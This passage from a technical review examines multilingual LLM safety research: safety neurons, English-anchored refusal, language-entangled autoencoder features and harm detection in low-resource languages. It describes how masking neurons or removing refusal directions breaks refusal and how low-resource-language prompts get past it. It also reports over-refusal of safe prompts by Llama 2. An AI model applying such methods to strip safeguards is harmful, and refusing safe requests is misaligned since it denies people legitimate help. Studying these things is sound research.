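Training the English safety neurons worked better than training random ones in every case. The paper calls the improvement from random neurons marginal, but in Llama 3.1 training them cut attack success on AdvBench-x by 25 points, compared with 30 for the safety neurons, so most of the improvement there must have come from the training data. The choice of neurons mattered much more in Qwen3, where training random ones barely changed the MultiJail result.

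It is also unclear which neurons the researchers trained. Going by the overlap figures, English safety neurons are about 0.16% of the attention neurons in Llama 3.1. The attention matrices hold roughly a sixth of the model's parameters, so training those neurons should change about 0.03% of all parameters. The paper reports 0.51%, which is close to the share for the full top 3% of attention neurons (3% / 6 = 0.5%). If the researchers trained that full 3%, more than 90% of the neurons they trained were just as important for ordinary requests.

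Safety training on English data alone had inconsistent effects across models. If refusal in other languages depends on English neurons, this training should make the model safer in all of them. This is roughly what happened in Llama 3.1, where attack success on AdvBench-x fell from 30.2% to 7.2%. Qwen3 improved slightly on one benchmark and got slightly worse on the other. In Gemma 2, attack success rose from 7.8% to 42.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety learned from English data does not carry over to other languages, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that those languages depend on the English neurons.

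The Gemma result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The same paper reports identical attack success rates for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 after training with LoRA, a method that needs less compute because it trains only small matrices added to the model. Two different models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both benchmarks, so at least one pair of figures is probably a copying error.

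English-only data worked much more consistently in *One Anchor for All*. Averaged over ten languages, training the shared neurons on this data reduced attack success on image-based requests from 30.1% to 4.9% in Gemma 3, from 23.6% to 5.7% in a vision version of Llama 3.2, and from 30.7% to 10.0% in Qwen3-VL. Training random neurons on the same data reduced the rates less, to 17.7%, 12.4% and 19.3%. English safety training can therefore improve safety in other languages without targeting shared neurons, although targeting them makes it more effective.

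In another test, Zhang and colleagues left one language at a time out of the safety training data for Llama 3.1 and tested the model on that language. With Bengali left out, attack success in Bengali fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one benchmark and from 72.9% to 15.2% on the other. (The benchmark labels seem to be swapped, because the paper's main results give 72.9% for AdvBench-x and 65.7% for MultiJail.) Safety training in six languages, including English, carried over to a seventh. This does not show that English was the link, because a language-general model would behave the same way.

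### Would another language work as an anchor?

Zhang and colleagues started from the hypothesis that multilingual models are centred on English, and defined a shared neuron as one shared with English. They tried no other language as the anchor, so they could not have found a different centre. For example, a neuron common to Chinese, Korean and Thai but missing from the English list would count as language-specific in all three.

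They also treated English as the only high-resource language and grouped Chinese with Bengali and Nepali, even for Qwen3. Yet Takase and Honda estimate that Chinese is second only to English in Qwen3's pretraining text, which makes it the most likely language to rival English as an anchor in this model.

The difference between the two models does not fit a simple link between the anchor and the language mix either. By the same estimates, English makes up more of Llama 3.1's pretraining text than of Qwen3's. If a larger share made English a stronger anchor, masking the neurons shared with English should have done more damage in Llama 3.1, but it did more in Qwen3 on both benchmarks. This is only weak evidence against the link, because the models also differ in their safety training and possibly in how many neurons the languages share.

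*Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, used no anchor. The researchers ranked feed-forward neurons in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 by how much more strongly they responded to unsafe prompts than to safe ones. They took the top 5,000 in each of English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, and kept the neurons that appeared on all six lists. These shared neurons made up about 21% of each list in Qwen3 and 27% in Llama 3.1. Each list holds less than 0.6% of the neurons examined, so six random lists of that length would share almost no neurons.

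Masking this common core raised attack success on MultiJail by 52.7 points in Qwen3 and 45.1 in Llama 3.1. Masking each language's full list raised it by 60.4 and 49.9 points, averaged over the same six languages. Masking about a quarter of the neurons therefore produced nearly nine-tenths of the effect. In Llama 3.1, masking the attention neurons shared with English had produced only a small part of it.

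The two studies examined different parts of the model and scored neurons differently, so both results could be right. But the comparison favours the common core. A neuron near the top of one language's list is more likely to make all six lists than one near the bottom, so the core probably contains the strongest neurons from each. It would be fairer to compare the core with an equally long list of each language's top-ranked neurons. Xie and colleagues made a similar comparison only for training, and only with English. Training the common core worked slightly better than training the equally large English set, leaving attack success at 7.5% rather than 8.3% in Qwen3 and 5.3% rather than 6.8% in Llama 3.1.

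Removing one language at a time and recomputing the shared core enlarged it by between 4.0% (without Italian) and 17.6% (without Bengali), averaged over three models. The increase from removing English falls within that range, so a few neurons are common to the other five languages but absent from the English list. Overall, the results suggest that the safety neurons are more general across languages than tied to English, at least for languages with a reasonable amount of text.

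In the older study, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite, that each language has its own safety neurons and that safety does not transfer between languages. They found that the safety neurons for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese typically overlapped by less than 30%. But safety neurons made up less than 1% of the model, so even a 20% overlap would be far above chance.

Their results also make it harder to say where refusal sits. In Llama 2, 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention matrices, and switching off those in the first ten layers almost completely destroyed refusal. Yet Xie and colleagues broke refusal in other models by masking only feed-forward neurons. Refusal probably depends on a chain of steps, and breaking any of them can stop it. Masking can find a necessary step, but that step may only detect harm or pass the signal on.

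### German, Chinese and the missing control

*One Anchor for All* also tried several other anchor languages in Qwen3-VL, and English gave the best safety results. However, the rest of the method stayed the same, including the final training on English data alone, which gives an advantage to neurons chosen for their overlap with English. A fair comparison with a Chinese anchor would need Chinese training data.

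Similarity between languages may matter as well as their share of the training text. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a second study of Qwen3-VL, applied the safety neurons found in German and in Chinese to French and Spanish. Both sets reduced attack success, and in some cases they worked better than the target language's own neurons, but the German neurons transferred better than the Chinese ones. Safety neurons also overlapped more among French, Spanish and German (around 55% to 60%) than between Chinese and the European languages (30% to 40%).

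Training share alone does not easily explain this. By Takase and Honda's estimates, all languages other than English and Chinese together make up less than 4% of Qwen3's pretraining text, so German must have far less text than Chinese. Qwen3-VL's own mix may differ somewhat. If the languages with the most text supplied the most widely shared safety neurons, Chinese should have been the better source. German is closer than Chinese to French and Spanish in vocabulary and grammar, and shares their alphabet.

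The result does not rule out an English anchor. German, French and Spanish are all closer to English than Chinese is, so they could resemble one another only because each shares neurons with English. To check this, the researchers would have to remove the English safety neurons from the German set and test whether the remaining neurons still worked in French.

The most useful missing experiment would add Chinese as a second anchor in the original attention study. Researchers could mask the safety neurons that Korean, Thai or Bengali shares with Chinese, and compare the damage with that from masking an equal number shared with English. Neurons on both lists would have to be masked separately, since they would otherwise make the two anchors look alike. If the model is language-general, masking should do about the same damage with either anchor, but if it is English-anchored, masking the neurons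 shared only with Chinese should have little effect.

Running the same test in both models would also help show whether the language mix matters. If pretraining creates the anchor, Chinese should work better as an anchor, relative to English, in Qwen3 than in Llama 3.1, which has a much smaller share of Chinese in its pretraining text. Korean and Thai would need separate results, because Korean has borrowed much of its vocabulary from Chinese, and that alone could make a Chinese anchor work better for Korean.

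## Safety features and language features in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) measures how closely a model's safety mechanisms are tied to the language of the prompt, which it calls entanglement. Refusal directions and safety neurons show only how much of these mechanisms languages share. Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found strong entanglement in the late layers of Llama and Qwen and very little in Gemma. However, their tools for Gemma came from a different source, which may explain part of the difference.

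### Choosing the features

Like the tool that Harrasse and colleagues trained, a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few features from a long list. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream. For example, writing the activation (3, 4) takes two features if the list holds only (1, 0) and (0, 1), but one if it also holds (0.6, 0.8), because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

Upadhyaya and Sikdar used one autoencoder for every layer of each model. Their prompts came from TechHazardQA, a set of 7,745 potentially harmful or unethical English questions about technology. They used Google Translate to translate the questions into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. A majority vote of three other language models determined whether each answer was harmful.

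For every feature, they compared its strength at the last token of the prompt with the label of the answer that followed. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other. If harmful and harmless answers are equally common, a feature that is active before every harmful answer and no others scores 1 bit, and one that is active equally often before both scores 0. They gave this number a sign:

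*score = mutual information × sign of (mean strength before harmful answers − mean strength before harmless answers)*

For each language and layer, the five features with the highest scores are the harm features, and the five with the most negative scores are the harmless features. Language features come from the same calculation with a different label, such as whether a prompt is in Hindi.

The names "harm feature" and "harmless feature" are a little misleading. Because all the prompts are potentially harmful, a harm feature picks out requests that the model is about to answer harmfully, while a harmless feature picks out those it is about to refuse or answer safely. Both are therefore closer to refusal than to the recognition of harm, although the paper often describes harm features as detecting harm.

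### Two measures of overlap

The simpler measure counts identical features:

*Jaccard overlap = number of features in both sets / number of features in either set*

With five features on each side and three in common, there are seven different features in all, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

Features that are separate entries in the list can also point in nearly the same direction. To measure this, Upadhyaya and Sikdar found the highest cosine between each feature in one set and any feature in the other, then averaged the five results. They call this average the decoder cosine. Random directions in Llama would score about 0.02. A feature that appears in both sets has a cosine of 1 with itself, so it adds 0.2 to the average.

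Jaccard overlap and decoder cosine can give very different results. In Qwen's late layers, the harm features for Hindi and the Hindi language features have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.090 but a decoder cosine of 0.570. Identical features can account for at most about 0.17 of that 0.570, so most of the similarity comes from different features with similar directions.

### Late safety signals and shared middle layers

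Upadhyaya and Sikdar divided each model's layers into early, middle and late thirds. For each model and language, they found the layer where harm features were most informative and the layer where harmless features were. Of these 48 peaks, 45 were in the late third, and the three exceptions were all in Llama. One exception was for English harm features, which peaked at layer 19, while those for the other seven languages peaked between layers 26 and 31. Qwen and Gemma showed no such gap between English and the other languages.

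Mutual information peaks where the coming answer is easiest to predict, which may be well after the layers that determine it. In tests by Aziz and colleagues on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, removing a direction weakened refusal most at layers before these peaks in both models.

Languages shared safety features most in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma. In Gemma's middle layers, the harmless features for German and Chinese had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.43, equivalent to sharing three features out of five, and a decoder cosine of 0.62. In Qwen, sharing peaked in the late layers, although the paper presents the middle-layer peak as a general result. The decoder cosine in Qwen's late layers reached 0.68 for the harm features of Arabic and Russian and 0.75 for the harmless features of Indonesian and Vietnamese.

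| Decoder cosine in the late layers | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm features and language features of the same language | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Safety features of two languages, highest for a pair with English | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Safety features of two languages, highest reported for a pair without English | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

In the early layers, entanglement (first row) was similar across the three models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.27 in Llama, 0.12 to 0.27 in Qwen and 0.09 to 0.22 in Gemma. In later layers, it rose in Llama and Qwen and fell in Gemma.

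One possible reason for late entanglement is that a model's output language is determined late. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied this by copying the last-token activation from a translation prompt that a model handled well into one that it handled badly. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1, copying could switch the output to English from layer 13 and began to transfer the sentence's content at layer 14. The choice between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, appeared only around layer 24. The order was the same in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3.

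By the late layers, a model may be computing the opening words of a refusal in a particular language, so a feature for those words would predict both the refusal and the language. This could explain the results for Llama and Qwen, but not why Gemma 2 differs, unless its output language is determined differently from Gemma 3's.

The paper is inconsistent about which safety features are more entangled with language. In its results, it reports that harm features in Llama become more tied to language in deeper layers, while harmless features become less tied to it. In its discussion, it says that harmless features are more language-dependent than harm features in both Llama and Qwen, and concludes that refusal is harder to transfer between languages than harm detection. The results do not clearly support that conclusion, and neither kind of feature measures harm detection.

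### English stands apart

English shared the fewest safety features with other languages in the late layers of all three models. In an English-anchored arrangement, language pairs that include English should instead share the most.

This result also seems to conflict with the finding that an English refusal direction works in many other languages. Both results can be right, because the two methods detect different things. Wang and colleagues subtracted the model's activations on harmless prompts from its activations on harmful ones, so their directions include any general signal of harmfulness. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used only potentially harmful prompts. A feature that is equally active on all of these prompts doesn't help predict which ones the model will refuse, so their method doesn't select it.

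Suppose English and Russian share one such feature, with a strength of 4, and each language has five features of its own, each with a strength of 1. If all these features are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two languages' directions is 16 / (16 + 5) = 0.76. Yet the five features that best predict refusal in English could all differ from the five that best predict it in Russian, giving a Jaccard overlap of zero.

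The isolation of English could also come from the prompts. The other seven languages may share the stilted phrasing of one translation system, although human checkers agreed with about 97% of a sample.

A feature may also change its meaning between languages. In an informal experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, one researcher looked for features that predicted refusal in English and tested them in Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. Most lost their predictive power, and some predicted compliance instead. The clearest example was active before refusals in English but before compliance in Japanese. Upadhyaya and Sikdar would list such a feature as harmless in English and harmful in Japanese, so their measures would not count it as shared.

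This experiment is weak evidence that reversals are common. The autoencoder had about 16,000 features. If all of them had varied enough to test, about 800 would have passed the usual 5% threshold in English by chance, and chance findings should disappear in other languages. The association in Japanese was strong, but the researcher also picked it out from many comparisons. The researcher judged refusal from the first 30 tokens of each answer, which may have missed Japanese refusals that begin with a polite preamble.

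### Removing and replacing features

Upadhyaya and Sikdar next changed the features while the models wrote the first 100 tokens of their answers. They measured the share of harmful answers, the share of lines still in the expected language, and the share of answers that judges rated highly fluent.

One test removed the five harm features for Hindi at the layer where they were most informative. Another, at layer 19, removed the harmless features for Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The cosine in the table is between Hindi harm features and Hindi language features for the first test, and between Vietnamese and Chinese safety features for the second.

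| Test and model | Cosine | Harmful answers | Lines in the expected language | Highly fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama 3.1 | 0.52 | 27.2% → 8.2% | Substantial drop | 76.1% |
| Hindi, Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 50.9% → 19.6% | Substantial drop | 79.3% |
| Hindi, Gemma 2 | 0.04 | 10.9% → 7.5% | Preserved | 95.4% |
| Vietnamese to Chinese, Llama 3.1 | 0.03 | 26.5% → 20.1% | −0.4 points | 98% |
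| Vietnamese to Chinese, Gemma 2 | 0.22 | 9.7% → 7.9% | −5.1 points | 90% |
| Vietnamese to Chinese, Qwen2.5 | 0.81 | 19.6% → 15.6% | −61.3 points | 64% |

The output language generally changes more when the cosine is higher. In the most extreme case, Qwen answered a Vietnamese question about disguising the contents of a package with a refusal in Chinese. The paper calls this a complete change of language, but a 61-point drop would be complete only if about 61% of the lines had been in Vietnamese to begin with.

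The Hindi comparison is less convincing than it looks. Gemma may have kept its Hindi because removing the features had little effect on the model overall. The removal cut harmful answers by only 31% in Gemma, compared with 70% in Llama and 61% in Qwen. The fluency scores do not quite follow the cosine either, since Llama had both the lower cosine and the lower fluency.

The reductions in harmful answers are also hard to interpret. The judges were told to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, so damage to a model's Hindi could look like an improvement in safety. In the Vietnamese test, all three models became slightly safer, although removing features that predict safe answers should, if anything, have made them more harmful. Qwen's improvement could come from broken text or from refusing more readily in Chinese. Some numbers also need checking. Llama's starting rate in Vietnamese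 is 26.45% on both TechHazardQA and a second benchmark, and Qwen's starting rate in Vietnamese is the same as its Hindi rate after the removal.

A control within Qwen provides the best evidence that entanglement causes the language change. Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated the Vietnamese test at the same layer, using safety features almost at right angles to the language features (cosines of 0.03 to 0.04, down from about 0.45). The share of Vietnamese lines changed by only about 1 percentage point, while harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 17.2%. The model, autoencoder and prompts were the same, so they can't explain why the two sets of safety features affected the language so differently.

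The control also shows that Qwen has safety features not tied to language, which produced about 60% of the original reduction in harmful answers. The entanglement score therefore describes the top five features, not everything in the model that affects safety.

Llama also has places where safety features and language features are largely separate. At layer 18, the harmless features for German had a cosine of only 0.09 with the German language features. Strengthening these harmless features reduced harmful answers from 28.3% to 16.2%. The share of German lines fell by about 6 points, and 92% of the answers were highly fluent.

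### The autoencoders' own training text

An autoencoder is trained on its own corpus, separate from the model's, and can only identify features that were common enough in that corpus for it to learn. The Llama and Qwen autoencoders were trained on the same corpus, but the Gemma autoencoders were trained on a different one.

| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Google's Gemma Scope |
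| Features per layer | 32,768 | 114,688 | 16,384 |
| Training text | 64% the Pile, 35% chat, 1% other | Same as Llama | Text like Gemma 1's pretraining data |
| Training tokens | 500 million | 500 million | 4 billion |

*The Pile* (2021) describes a public collection of text that is about 97.4% English. By that figure, only about 8 million of the 500 million tokens would be non-English text from this collection. (Upadhyaya and Sikdar used a version without the copyrighted parts, so the language mix may differ slightly.) The chat text comes from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of a million conversations from a public website. It covers 154 languages, and the most common are English, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Hindi are all outside the top five.

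Gemma's autoencoders were probably trained mostly on English as well. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that the autoencoders did worse on Europarl, a multilingual collection, than on any other kind of text they tested. They suggest this is because the training text was mostly English.

The language of the text used to train an autoencoder affects what it can find. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared autoencoders trained only on English Wikipedia with others trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, using Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The multilingual autoencoders generally gave better control over the output language, and the gains were larger in Gemma. Another public set of autoencoders for Llama separated languages less clearly than the model's raw activations did.

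Autoencoders trained heavily on English could produce both main results. An autoencoder with many features for English and few for Hindi or Vietnamese might represent English refusals with specialised features and refusals in other languages with a few shared ones, which would make English look isolated. Those shared features might also have to represent both the language and the refusal, which would look like entanglement. Upadhyaya and Sikdar checked how accurately their autoencoders reconstructed activations, but only on the training mix and English Wikipedia, so the accuracy for Hindi is unknown.

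This problem should affect all three models, so it can't by itself explain why Gemma differs. The lack of chat text in the training data for Gemma's autoencoders might explain it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on a small Qwen1.5 chat model, reports that autoencoders trained on the Pile failed to break the model's refusal direction into a few meaningful features, and that training on chat data worked better. The Llama and Qwen autoencoders were trained on data that included 35% chat text, whereas Google trained Gemma's on ordinary pretraining text, using the base model, the version before instruction and safety training. Gemma's autoencoders may therefore lack the features most specific to refusal, which would also explain why removing the top five had so little effect.

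Lieberum and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the base model preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as autoencoders trained on the chat model itself, which is somewhat reassuring. But they also found that the base-model autoencoders did less well at reconstructing the activations, and they suggest that some chat-specific features could be missing without much effect on overall prediction.

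The autoencoders also differ in their number of features. As an autoencoder gets larger, a broad feature can split into several narrower ones, and similar features in the safety and language sets would raise the decoder cosine. Qwen has the most features and the highest late entanglement, followed by Llama and then Gemma. Three models are too few to establish a link, and sharing between languages follows a different order, with Gemma above Llama. But the number of features is a simpler explanation for the differences in late entanglement than any based on the models' training, and nobody has ruled it out.

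Reconstruction quality can also vary greatly between models. With different sets of autoencoders, Qian and Scherrer measured scores of 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma 3, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen3.5 and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1, where 1 is perfect. They treated the weaker feature results for Qwen and Llama as a limit of the autoencoders, not as a difference between the models.

### Does the language mix explain the differences?

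The language mix poorly explains the contrast in entanglement, even if the autoencoders measured it correctly. English dominates the pretraining corpora of both Llama and Gemma, whereas Qwen2.5's probably also includes a large minority of Chinese text. If the dominance of English caused the entanglement, Llama should resemble Gemma, but it resembles Qwen instead.

Comparing languages within one model is more useful, since the model's training and the autoencoders stay the same. Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed harm features from Llama on the second benchmark, MultiJail, in four languages. Harm and language features were least entangled in English, with a cosine of 0.18, compared with 0.33 in Arabic, 0.41 in Chinese and 0.47 in Vietnamese. Removing the harm features also disrupted the output language least in English. Both results are what we would expect from the language mix. But Chinese was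 more entangled than Arabic, although Llama 3.1 was probably pretrained on more Chinese than Arabic. The autoencoders also represent English best, which could explain the English results too.

Qwen's late-layer sharing is the result most likely to reflect its language mix. Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese had similar safety features and formed a cluster that excluded English. If Chinese anchored this cluster, the most similar pairs should include Chinese. The paper lists the three most similar pairs for harm features and the three for harmless ones, and only one of the six, Vietnamese and Chinese, does. The cluster looks more like features common to several non-English languages than a Chinese counterpart to an English anchor.

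Upadhyaya and Sikdar write that they cannot establish whether pretraining data, safety training or architecture causes the differences between models. The choice of autoencoder is another possible cause, and it would be the easiest to rule out. Researchers could train autoencoders of the same size on the same multilingual chat text for all three models. The autoencoders in *Multilingual Steering by Design* took about three hours each on one graphics processor, so training one for each of the three models' 102 layers would take roughly 300 hours at a similar scale.

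A model with a more even language mix would then make a useful comparison. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* reports that features are mostly shared across languages in a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed to balance more than 70 languages. That result concerns features in general, not safety features specifically. Tiny Aya's safety features could be tested using prompts written by native speakers and autoencoders trained on balanced text. If the English ones were also separate from those of other languages, English dominance in pretraining would be an unlikely cause.

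## Whether models recognise harm in languages where they fail to refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have missed the harm, or detected it and still not refused. Two papers from 2026 disagree about which explains most failures. Aziz and colleagues argued in June that models usually still represent the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. Balani and Panda replied in September that the evidence for this came from a test that was too easy (*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, 2026).

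How much the language mix could explain a failure to refuse depends on whether the model recognises the harm. A model that saw very little Swahili in pretraining may be unable to tell harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones. If it can tell them apart but answers anyway, a shortage of Swahili text is a less obvious cause, and safety training is a more likely one.

### Refusal falls further than detection

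Aziz and colleagues added nine languages to PolyRefuse, Wang and colleagues' set of translated prompts, bringing the total to 23. Six are low-resource by their share of Common Crawl: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
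|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

In Yoruba and Amharic, Qwen2.5 refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates. It refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, and 4.4% and 5.4% in Amharic. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the answers, was told to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal, so some of the Amharic failures to refuse harmful requests may be unusable answers rather than harmful ones.

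To test whether models detect harm, the researchers computed a single harmful-minus-harmless direction from the ten high-resource languages. They then scored each prompt in the other languages by how far its activation lay along that direction. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the lowest-scoring ones. Llama 3.1 answered more than half of the harmful requests in Khmer, for example, although these tended to score higher than harmless ones.

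Removing the same direction in the middle layers reduced refusal of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 and to below 15% in the other two models.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

Harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, even where they still scored higher than harmless prompts in the same language. A threshold that suits English can therefore miss them. But if harmful Swahili prompts score about 4 and harmless ones about 1, one labelled prompt of each kind would be enough to move the threshold to about 2.5, which separates the two groups.

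The real classifiers behaved much like this. Thresholds set on high-resource data often worked poorly, especially for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and adding one or two labelled examples of each kind often improved them. For Gemma 2, a classifier given examples from a different low-resource language did almost as well as one given examples from the target language. The same substitution reduced performance much more for Llama 3.1.

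This threshold is part of the researchers' classifier, and the model's own refusal mechanism may work differently. But a weak signal and a fixed threshold inside the model would also explain why Qwen2.5 needed stronger steering along the direction in lower-resource languages.

### What a few examples repaired

Aziz and colleagues then used a classifier to control refusal while the model was answering. The classifier used ten directions from the high-resource languages instead of one. They added the harmfulness direction if the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. They measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

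| Model | No intervention | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, average refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. No weights changed, so the models must already have been able to refuse in these languages. The examples mattered most for Llama 3.1, which, without them, became less selective about which requests it refused.

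After the push, Gemma 2 still answered about 9% of harmful requests, and the classifier had labelled nearly all of these (93.7%) harmless. Qwen2.5 still answered about 37%. The classifier had correctly labelled two-thirds of those requests harmful, but the push had not produced a refusal, so a better threshold would fix only a minority of Qwen2.5's remaining failures. Qwen2.5 did worst in Amharic, where it did not refuse 52.1% of harmful prompts after the push, although the classifier had correctly labelled 83.6% of all harmful Amharic prompts.

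The classifier also worked on two other benchmarks, whose harmful prompts native speakers had translated, edited or written. On the Indonesian benchmark, which also covers Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, the intervention raised Qwen2.5's refusal rate from 6.0% to 68.1%. However, neither benchmark has matching harmless prompts, so the researchers again used the same kind of everyday instructions for comparison, which leaves open the objection that the harmless prompts were too easy.

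### Easy and hard negatives

In a test of harm detection, the harmless prompts are called negatives. If the harmful prompt is "How do I kill a person?", a request for a soup recipe is an easy negative. Its topic and wording are different, so a classifier could tell the two apart by detecting the word "kill". "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program, is a hard negative. It has the same form and verb as the harmful prompt, so the classifier has to use the meaning of the whole sentence.

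PolyRefuse's harmless prompts come from Alpaca and are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested how much this matters in English, training probes for five models on harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless prompts from Alpaca. The probes' AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 on a broad test to 0.701–0.860 on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic.

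Balani and Panda extended the comparison to nine other languages. For easy negatives, they also used AdvBench and Alpaca. For hard ones, they used XSTest, but their description of it is confusing because they call the 200 prompts they treat as harmful "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". If that were true, both groups would be safe and the test could not compare harmful prompts with safe ones.

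Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe English questions for *XSTest* to find out whether models refuse too much. The questions cover ten types, with 25 each, including homonyms ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, safe contexts such as video games, and historical events. They then made small edits to turn these into a contrast set of 200 clearly unsafe questions, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". These numbers match Balani and Panda's, so Balani and Panda probably labelled the prompts correctly but described them the wrong way round.

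Alarming words can mislead models. Röttger and colleagues found that the largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions.

For each set, Balani and Panda trained a probe on the English prompts at the layer where it worked best in English, then tested it on translations. The table shows how much lower the AUROC was with hard negatives than with easy ones. Balani and Panda class Spanish, Mandarin and French as high-resource; Hindi, Vietnamese and Arabic as medium-resource; and Telugu, Swahili and Amharic as low-resource.

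| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.276 |
| Aya Expanse (8 billion) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.251 |

On Qwen2.5, the probe's AUROC for Amharic fell from 0.977 on the easy test to 0.561 on the harder one, with a 95% interval of 0.496 to 0.601, so it may have done no better than guessing on the harder test. An easy test can therefore greatly overstate how well a probe detects harm in a language.

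The easy-negative and hard-negative conditions used different harmful prompts and probe layers, although Balani and Panda write that they differ only in how surface form relates to meaning. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the best layer was 13 for easy negatives and 23 for hard ones. The languages may share fewer representations in late layers, so a probe trained on English may transfer worse from layer 23, whatever it detects. Testing the hard negatives at layer 13 would show how much of the fall in performance comes from the change of layer, and would need no new data.

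The probe's scores may also partly reflect memorisation, because the researchers trained it on all 450 English prompts in each set and tested it on translations of the same prompts. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can partly memorise individual prompts. If a French translation produces nearly the same activation as its English original, the probe can classify it correctly without recognising harm. The high scores in French and Spanish may therefore be somewhat inflated, and the lower scores in other languages may partly reflect how closely each translation's activation matches the original's. For the English score, the researchers left the test prompts out of training, and the probe still reached 0.997, so it had learned more than individual prompts.

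### Was the translation to blame?

Hard negatives are harder to translate than ordinary instructions. "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" can turn into a question about an explosion. *Be My Cheese?* (2026), a benchmark of translation by language models, reports average quality ratings of 1.65 out of 3 for idioms and 1.45 for puns, compared with about 2.2 for holidays and other cultural concepts. Balani and Panda used a small translation model with 600 million parameters.

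Translation quality, as measured by chrF, can't explain why AUROC on Qwen2.5 fell much further in Telugu than in Vietnamese or Arabic. chrF scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 100, based on short runs of characters. When the translations were translated back into English and compared with the original, all three languages scored about 68, but AUROC fell by 0.019 in Vietnamese, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.208 in Telugu.

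However, back-translation can miss the errors that matter for XSTest. If the translator translates "kill time" word for word into Telugu, the Telugu phrase may suggest violence, but a word-for-word back-translation restores the English idiom and gets a perfect score.

A rough calculation limits how much damage wordplay could do. Homonyms and figures of speech make up 50 of the 250 safe prompts. If the probe ranked all the others correctly and could only guess on these 50, its AUROC would be

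*(200 × 1 + 50 × 0.5) / 250 = 0.90*

Even if all 50 looked more harmful than every truly harmful prompt, the AUROC would be 0.80. Qwen2.5 scored 0.791 for Telugu, 0.786 for Swahili and 0.561 for Amharic. Bad translations of wordplay could therefore explain much of the fall in Telugu and Swahili, but they can't explain Amharic's much lower score.

Balani and Panda also calculated how well the resource tier predicts the fall when chrF is held constant. The partial correlation was 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and 0.71 for Aya, with reported p-values of 0.038 and 0.032. These p-values match the formula for an ordinary correlation over nine languages, which does not account for the extra variable. The usual correction for that variable gives about 0.056 and 0.049, on either side of the conventional 0.05 cut-off. The pattern is suggestive, but nine languages are too few to confirm it.

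### Tokenizer fertility

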